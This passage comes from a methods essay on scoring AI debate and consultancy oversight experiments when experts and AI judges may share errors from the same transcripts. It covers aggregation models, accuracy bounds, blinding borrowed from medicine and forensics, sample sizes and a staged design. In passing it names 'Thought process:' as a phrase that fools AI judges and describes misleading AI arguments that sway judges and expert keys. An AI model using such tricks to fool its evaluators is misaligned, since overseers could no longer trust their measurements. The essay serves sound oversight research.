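An Ising model can represent the effect of a shared transcript fairly well. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a hidden influence on all the judges reduces to pairwise couplings if it is weak, but also requires terms for larger groups of judges if it is strong. The influence is strong in the earlier worked example, where judges' accuracy falls from 90% to 15%. Even so, an Ising model with the correct accuracies and pairwise agreement predicts that three judges will all be wrong on 11.7% of questions, close to the true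 12.4%.

But the votes would not lead the fitting procedure to those values. As with the random-effects model, a solution with almost no coupling fits the judges' votes about as well, and its labels are the answers the transcripts support.

*CARE* tries to separate an item's quality from shared confounders, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates which judges remain linked after allowing for influences common to the whole panel, then forms three groups of judges that should be independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. If quality is either high or low and a single confounder is either present or absent, there are four kinds of item, and *CARE* can use the joint pattern of the three groups' scores to estimate how each group responds to each kind.

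This structure fits a shared transcript well, with the truth of the claim as the quality and a misleading transcript as the confounder. But by default, CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation, and counts the kinds of item with the highest scores as good. In the worked example, the four kinds are:

| Claim | Transcript | Judges who say "true" | Label under CARE's default rule |
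|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | 90% | True |
| False | Misleading | 85% | True |
| True | Misleading | 15% | False |
| False | Sound | 10% | False |

The rule mislabels every claim with a misleading transcript. This also assumes that CARE could tell the four kinds apart, which it couldn't do if all the judges responded to the transcripts in the same way. CARE can instead use a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor, which could solve the labelling problem if the raters had not read the transcripts.

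The published tests used 11 to 20 fairly small AI models as judges. On six datasets of numerical scores, CARE had a lower error than all four alternatives, by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. At least one of its two versions came first on five of six datasets with two possible labels. But the choice of version mattered. On one dataset of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time, the other 54.3%, and majority voting 62.6%.

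In another test, all the judges graded the same worthless answer, a phrase or symbol known to fool AI judges. Majority voting accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, while CARE never did. CARE still accepted other phrases and symbols up to 50% of the time. Unlike judges in a debate, these judges could see the correct answer.

**JABER.** *JABER* starts with a label that someone has already assigned and decides whether to accept it, ask another judge to check it, obtain a new label or send it to an arbiter. It keeps track of two unknowns together: whether the label is correct ($z$ = 1 or 0) and whether a shared bias is active ($\xi$ = 1 or 0). The probability that a judge supports the label is

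$$P(\text{support}) = \sigma\big((2z-1)\,w + \xi\,b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $w$ is how well the judge can tell right labels from wrong ones, and $b$ is the push from the bias. If $w$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, a judge supports a correct label without bias 73% of the time, and a wrong label with bias equally often. No number of further checks can then separate these two explanations.

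Suppose the label initially has a 70% chance of being correct, and there is a 20% chance that a bias favours it. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, repeated checks raise JABER's probability that the label is correct to 90%, where it stays. A method that assumes the checks are independent would become certain of the wrong label. In theory, a check that the bias affects differently can resolve the uncertainty.

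Of the three methods, JABER represents a shared transcript most directly. Its bias stays the same through repeated checks, as a transcript does, and has a direction, which in consultancy would be the side the consultant argues. But JABER needs values for $w$ and $b$ in advance, which researchers would have to estimate from questions with known answers.

JABER's fact-checking test also resembles a shared transcript more closely than the other methods' tests do. For each of 40 claims, the AI judges received the same background account, which could be misleading. An arbiter model looked for evidence itself and never saw the account. JABER made no errors, and the version that assumed independence made one. JABER's costs were 2.7% lower than those of a version that tracked the two unknowns separately, but 19% higher when the researchers reduced the penalties for errors and unresolved claims.

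One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*, which was 21 September 1937. The shared account gave the date as 22 September, and both a check and a new label supported that error. JABER gave the wrong date a 76% chance of being correct but still sent the claim to the arbiter, which found the right date. The model of shared bias prompted the extra check, but only a rater who had not read the account could correct the mistake.

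The researchers also examined existing AI verdicts on pairs of answers designed to mislead. Later verdicts supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so agreement was almost no evidence that the choice was right.

### What agreement alone can rule out

All these methods depend on assumptions about how errors coincide. The alternative is to allow any pattern of dependence and work out which accuracies are still possible.

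Disagreement between raters gives a little information about their accuracy. When two raters give different answers to a question with two options, one of them must be wrong. If a judge and an expert disagree on 24% of such questions, their error rates must add up to at least 24%, so they can't both have accuracy above 88%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to questions with more options. The method goes through every possible split of the correct answers among the options and raises an alarm if no split would let all the raters meet a chosen standard.

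The alarm has no false positives, however strongly the errors depend on each other, and an answer key can count as one more rater. But the alarm can't show which rater is wrong, and it never goes off when the raters agree on a wrong answer. A transcript that misleads both the judge and the expert would make an alarm less likely.

Agreement alone can't determine how many claims are true. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for AI raters whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Each pattern of answers might be as common for true claims as for false ones. The answers would then contain no information about the truth, and any share of true claims from 0% to 100% would fit the data. Assuming that raters say "true" at least as often for true claims as for false ones doesn't rule this out, because the two rates could still be equal.

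Outside information about accuracy does help. If a rater says "true" on a share $r$ of claims, and has a sensitivity of at least $Se$ and a specificity of at least $Sp$, the share of true claims $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\frac{r+Sp-1}{Sp} \le \pi \le \frac{r}{Se},$$

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 called 56.2% toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, which gives a range of 50% to 71%. Adding two more AI raters and the full pattern of agreement among all three did not narrow the range. Keeping only the number of "toxic" votes for each response, without recording who cast them, widened it to 35% to 73%.

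### Bounds on a judge's accuracy

Researchers running oversight experiments often fix the share of true claims in advance and need to know the judge's accuracy. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on a medical test's sensitivity and specificity when researchers know how accurate the reference is but not how its errors relate to the test's. The same reasoning gives limits on a judge's overall accuracy.

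Suppose a judge agrees with the key on 76% of two-option questions and the key is right on 90%, as in the worked example. Let $x$ be the share of questions on which both are wrong. The judge agrees with a correct key on $0.76 - x$ of the questions and corrects a wrong key on $0.10 - x$, so the judge's true accuracy is

$$a = (0.76-x)+(0.10-x) = 0.86-2x.$$

The key is wrong on only 10% of questions, so $x$ must lie between 0 and 0.10:

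| Share of the key's mistakes that the judge repeats | Judge's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Half | 76% |
| 55%, as in the worked example | 75% |
| All | 66% |

The judge's true accuracy is therefore between 66% and 86%, and without further assumptions these data can't narrow the range. More questions would only reduce the sampling error in the 76%. If researchers knew only that the key was between 85% and 95% accurate, the range would widen to between 61% and 91%.

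The original range halves if we also assume that, when the reference is wrong, the test is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. Obradović calls this a *tendency to wrongly agree*. For the judge, $x$ is then at least 0.05, and true accuracy is between 66% and 76%, with the measured score as the upper limit. This assumption is plausible if the expert and the judge relied on the same misleading transcripts, but much harder to justify if the expert was blind.

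The range can be narrow enough to correct a misleading figure. In a company's study, a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections found by a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. Obradović assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and calculated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections. This range is narrow because the rapid test rarely detected an infection that PCR had missed.

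Comparisons between protocols are less certain. If debate judges score 76% and consultancy judges 70% against a key that is 90% accurate, the true difference could be anywhere from 26 points in favour of debate to 14 points in favour of consultancy. The higher-scoring judges are certain to be more accurate only if the gap is more than twice the key's error rate, which is 20 points here.

Michael and colleagues found a gap of 10 points between debate and consultancy. If their answer key was right on 92.5% of questions, the gap would have to exceed 15 points to rule out every possible pattern of shared errors. These bounds don't use the fact that the key was blind.

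## Keeping experts and judges from reading the same arguments

The bounds on a judge's accuracy are wide because the judge may repeat any share of the mistakes in the answer key. Before collecting data, experimenters can remove one reason for repeated mistakes by making sure the experts who write the key never see the arguments the judge sees.

### Blinding in medical test studies

The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* is a checklist for judging the quality of medical test studies. In its two questions about blinding, reviewers check whether the people who read the new test knew the results of the reference standard, and whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the results of the new test. According to the *QUADAS-2* background document, the risk of bias for the new test depends on how subjective the reading is and which test came first. Reviewers may drop the question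 about the new test's readers if the test is objective, and they can count those readers as blind if they always finished before the reference standard began. A revised checklist, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, one of the first steps in QUADAS-3 is to describe an ideal trial, before reviewers assess any real study.

STARD, a list of what researchers should report about such studies, covers the same topic. The EQUATOR Network's *Information available to performers or readers of the index test* explains that accuracy estimates will be too high if the new test's results guide the final diagnosis, especially when the diagnosis is subjective. But someone reading a test with too little information may do worse than in normal practice, so STARD doesn't recommend for or against blinding and only requires researchers to report who knew what. Sounderajah,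 Guni and colleagues (2025) extended the list to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

These rules are too weak for oversight experiments, which have to hide both the judge's verdict and the transcript from the experts. The verdict corresponds to the new test's result, so an experiment could satisfy both QUADAS-2 questions even if every expert had read every transcript, as long as nobody saw anyone else's answer. Alkhattab and Bokhary found a similar gap in five reporting guidelines, including STARD-AI. All five cover how researchers made the reference labels, but not whether they made them independently of the test.

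### Ways to separate experts from transcripts

The simplest option is to finish the answer key before the AI writes anything about the questions, so that its arguments and verdicts can't influence the experts. The four debate experiments described earlier all did this, and it takes little work when a suitable dataset already exists. It doesn't address shared errors that come from difficult questions or prior beliefs. It is also becoming harder to arrange because specialists use AI in their own work, as some of the people who supplied TheoPhysEval's solutions did. A specialist who asks a chatbot about a question may read an AI's argument before the experiment's debaters have started.

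Experts could also answer twice, once before reading the transcript and once after, with the experimenters keeping both answers. Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes it as starting with the evidence itself and leaving the more biasing information until later. For example, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*, 2024).

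Forensic scientists have good reason to do this. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which trained fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

The blind answer has to be final, or experts will go back and adjust it. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), participants judged whether each of four people had died by suicide, homicide or some other cause. They gave one opinion after seeing the autopsy findings and another after seeing background information, and could not change an opinion once they had given it. Some saw the autopsy findings first and others saw the background first, so the researchers could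 separate the effect of the information from the effect of its order.

Order probably matters in oversight experiments too. Experts who answer before reading a transcript may defend their first answer, in which case their second answer would understate how much the transcript influences someone who reads it before answering.

A second answer from the same expert also isn't independent of the first. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that the accuracy of two tests in sequence depends on the conditional dependence between them. They also warn of bias when earlier results decide who gets the later test and the analysis ignores this. Experimenters who can collect second answers on only some questions should therefore choose those questions at random. Choosing the ones on which the expert disagreed with the judge would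 bring back the problem with discrepant analysis.

If experts can't answer without an AI's help, experimenters can give them a different transcript from the judge's. This removes shared errors caused by a chance mistake in one transcript, but not those caused by an argument the AI makes every time. Using another developer's model for the second transcript might help, though the frontier models compared earlier shared many mistakes.

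Experimenters can also randomly assign experts to be blind or exposed. This measures how the transcripts affect the exposed experts, though it doesn't protect them from that effect.

Finally, experimenters can settle some questions by running a program or a proof checker, since arguments can't influence the result. Someone still has to translate the question into code or a formal statement. That person should not see the arguments, because a misleading one could affect the translation.

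The choice of questions to verify matters as much as the method of verification. *QUADAS-2* gives the example of a blood test for clots in the lungs. Patients who tested positive had a lung scan, while those who tested negative had only follow-up appointments. Doctors could miss a clot in the second group, and the study would then count the blood test's mistake as a correct result. Experimenters should choose questions for verification at random and verify them all in the same way.

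The experimenters should also wait until the experts have answered before settling the questions in the subsample. Experts who can settle a question by running code will do so, and the transcript will hardly affect them. Errors on such questions would be poor evidence about questions where experts must rely on judgement. A better subsample would consist of questions that look like all the others but that the experimenters later settle with an expensive measurement or simulation.

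Medical researchers rarely make this kind of check. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used a panel of experts as the reference standard. Only one compared the panel's diagnoses with a single gold standard in a subgroup of patients.

| Design | Errors from a shared transcript | Influence of the judge's verdict | Difficulty and prior beliefs |
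|---|---|---|---|
| Key fixed before any AI text | Removed | Removed | Remain |
| Blind answer, then exposed answer | Removed from the blind answer | Removed if the verdict stays hidden | Remain |
| Different transcripts | Partly removed | Removed if the verdict stays hidden | Remain |
| Random assignment to blind or exposed | Present in the exposed key, but measurable | Removed if the verdict stays hidden | Remain |
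| Verified subsample | Removed for those questions | Removed for those questions | Removed for those questions |

### What random assignment measures

Suppose experimenters score the same verdicts against two keys, one from exposed experts and one from blind experts. The judge's true accuracy $a$ is the same in both cases. Let $k_E$ and $k_B$ be the accuracy of the exposed and blind keys, and let $c_E$ and $c_B$ be their error covariances with the judge. Subtracting one apparent accuracy from the other gives

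$$A_E - A_B = (2a-1)(k_E-k_B) + 2(c_E-c_B).$$

Random assignment makes the two groups of experts alike on average, apart from what they read, so the left-hand side measures the effect of the transcripts on the judge's score. It doesn't show whether the score changed because the key became more accurate or because the key's errors became more like the judge's.

Suppose a judge scores 70% against the blind key and 76% against the exposed one. Both of these explanations fit:

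| | Shared errors | Better key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's true accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| Blind key's accuracy | 90% | 83.3% |
| Exposed key's accuracy | 90% | 93.3% |
| Covariance with the blind key | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance with the exposed key | 0.03 | 0 |
| Score against the blind key | 70% | 70% |
| Score against the exposed key | 76% | 76% |

The shared-errors column describes the judge and experts from the worked example and adds a blind key of equal accuracy. In the better-key column, the transcripts only helped the experts. No number of additional questions of the same kind would show which column is right.

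A difference of zero would not prove that the transcripts were harmless. Misleading transcripts could leave the judge guessing, and right half the time, while also changing some of the experts' answers from right to wrong. The judge would then lose credit on half of those questions and gain it on the other half, so its score would stay the same however many mistakes the transcripts added to the answer key.

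A verified subsample can distinguish the explanations because it shows how often each key is right. The keys' accuracy differs by 10 points in the better-key column and is equal in the shared-errors column. If the keys disagree on 18% of questions, verifying about 135 randomly chosen questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The keys would disagree on only about 24 of those, which provide all the information about which key is better. Experimenters could save effort by verifying a larger share of the disagreements, as long as they also verify some agreements and weight the results accordingly.

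### How many questions this takes

A six-point difference is hard to detect. If each group of experts answers its own set of questions, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of finding the difference with the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[A_E(1-A_E)+A_B(1-A_B)]}{(A_E-A_B)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3924}{0.0036} \approx 855.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two groups would need 1,710 questions in total.

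Published debate experiments with people as judges are much smaller. Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions over about six months, divided among four conditions, the largest with 154 sessions. With 154 questions in each group, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, which took more than a thousand hours, but their main test used 47 questions. Its 953 verdicts would not count as 953 questions here, because all verdicts on a question are scored against the same answer in the key.

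Pairing makes the experiment much cheaper. If a blind expert and an exposed expert answer every question, the judge's score can differ only where the two experts disagree. Let $D$ be the share of questions on which they do. The number of questions required is then

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[D-(A_E-A_B)^2]}{(A_E-A_B)^2}.$$

Two experts who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors will disagree on 18% of questions. The experiment would then need about 385 questions in total instead of 1,710. If one expert answers both times and changes 10% of the answers, the experiment would need about 210 questions, but the expert's reluctance to change an answer could hide part of the effect.

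Pairing can also let arguments about one question affect an expert's blind answers to others. An expert who reads a transcript about one chemical reaction may remember it when answering a blind question about another. Michael and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by letting each participant judge only one question about each story. In a paired experiment, an expert could answer blind on some topics and read transcripts on others, but should not do both within a topic.

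### The case for letting experts read the arguments

The most serious objection to keeping experts blind is that they miss errors. All 12 experts in the teaching-video study by Dong and colleagues accepted a false statement about meiosis that the AI had caught, and TheoPhysEval's specialists found mistakes in their own solutions only after an AI disagreed.

The effect on scores can be severe. If the blind key's errors are independent of the judge's, its score is

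$$A_B = (1-k_B) + (2k_B-1)\,a.$$

A blind key that is right 90% of the time shrinks a 10-point difference between two judges to 8 points. On questions so hard that blind experts are right only 60% of the time, the difference shrinks to 2 points, and detecting it would take at least 25 times as many questions as with a perfect key. If reading the transcripts raised the experts to 90%, the exposed key might well be better, even with some shared errors. In the shared-errors column above, the exposed score of 76% is closer to the judge's true accuracy of 75% than the blind score of 70% is.

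Expert time is also scarce. A typical TheoPhysEval problem can take an expert a day. At that rate, one person would need more than seven years for the 1,710 answers in the unpaired experiment and more than three years for the 770 in the paired one. Checking an argument is often faster than working out an answer from scratch, so experts who read the AI-generated arguments could cover more questions.

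Forensic scientists have had a similar debate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a persistent argument that examiners decide more accurately when they know the context of a case. In reply, it cites Bill Thompson's analysis showing that if irrelevant information makes examiners quicker to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This reply is weaker for oversight experiments because an AI's argument about a physics problem may contain the step that the expert overlooked, whereas a suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match.

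So there is a good case for letting experts read the arguments at some point, while keeping their blind answers. If the blind key's errors are independent of the judge's and the key is right more than half the time, a more accurate judge always gets a higher expected score, as the formula for $A_B$ shows. An exposed key may be more accurate, but errors it shares with a judge can rank a less accurate judge higher, as they did for the sceptical judge described earlier. If experimenters also know how accurate the blind key is, they can solve the formula for $a$ and correct the score.

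Scoring every judge against both keys keeps this advantage and still lets the experts learn from the AI. If debate beats consultancy on both keys, shared transcripts are unlikely to fully explain the result. If debate does better only on the exposed key, the experimenters know which questions to investigate.

Experimenters should recheck some agreements as well as the disagreements, since rechecking disagreements alone can only raise the score. They also shouldn't let the judge's verdict determine which questions they check. Pavlou and colleagues explain that if only patients who test positive on a new test receive the reference test, the new test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low. A judge's measured sensitivity and specificity would be skewed in the same way if experimenters verified only the claims the judge accepted.

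Adjudicators can settle questions that nobody can verify. They should see an argument for every possible answer, in the same format and in random order, without knowing whether an expert or an AI wrote each one. Hiding the source prevents them from trusting or dismissing an argument because of who wrote it. Showing an argument for every answer avoids the one-sidedness of consultancy, though someone may have to write any that are missing.

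Hiding the source doesn't make a misleading argument less persuasive. The judges in the detective study by Liu and colleagues heard both sides, and the rewritten speeches still shifted their verdicts. An adjudicated answer key is therefore still exposed to the AI's arguments. One safeguard is to change an answer only when the adjudicator can name a fact that an outsider could check, not merely because the adjudicator found the objection convincing. The AI's objection about meiosis would pass this test, because an outsider could settle it with a biology textbook.

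### What blinding cannot remove

Blinded experts still make mistakes. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a study in which two blinded specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 22%, and more if they were both wrong about any of the same teeth.

Blinding also does not remove any cause of shared error that existed before the experiment, such as the conventional wisdom of the web design practitioners in Dooskin's study. If a textbook contains a mistake, the expert may have studied that textbook and the AI may have trained on it. The AI can then pass the mistake on to the judge, whose wrong answer will match the blind key.

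The covariance with a blind key, $c_B$, may therefore be positive, so even if every expert was blind, experimenters still need verified questions to estimate a judge's true accuracy.

### A complete design

The following design combines these options for 400 questions, each with two possible answers. Two experts work on each question, and a coin toss for each topic decides which of them is blind. The stages run in order, except that verification can start any time after the experts have answered.

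| Stage | Who | What they read | What they don't see | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blind expert | The question and the usual reference works | Any AI text about the question | A final answer, with reasons |
| 2 | AI debaters | The question and any source material | The experts' answers | One transcript |
| 3 | Judge | The question and the transcript | The experts' answers | A verdict |
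| 4 | Exposed expert | The question, the reference works and the same transcript | The verdict and the other expert's answer | An answer, with reasons |
| 5 | Blind expert again | The same transcript | The verdict and the other expert's answer | A second answer, kept beside the first |
| 6 | Verifier, for 135 random questions | The question and a procedure fixed in advance | The transcript and all answers | The result of the measurement, program or proof |
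| 7 | Adjudicator, for every disagreement and a random sample of agreements | An argument for each answer | Who wrote each argument, the verdict and the verifier's result | An answer and the fact that decided it |

The experimenters should publish this table with their results because it shows who could have known what. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* recommends a flow chart of the order of testing for the same reason. If 400 questions are too many for one pair of experts, several pairs can divide them. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018) divided its patients at random between two panels of three experts and gave 20 patients to both panels to measure how well they agreed.

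The main score is the share of all 400 questions on which the judge's verdict matches the blind key from stage 1. The experimenters correct this score using the verified questions. They take the share of those questions on which the judge was right, subtract the share on which the judge agreed with the blind key, and add the difference to the main score. With the judge and blind key from the shared-errors column, the corrected score would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the verified questions alone.

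Scoring the same verdicts against the stage 4 answers gives the exposed-minus-blind difference, and the verified questions show how much of that difference comes from a more accurate answer key. Comparing stages 4 and 5 shows whether experts stick to their first answers. Analysts who also fit a latent class model can fix the transcript loadings at zero for the stage 1 answers.
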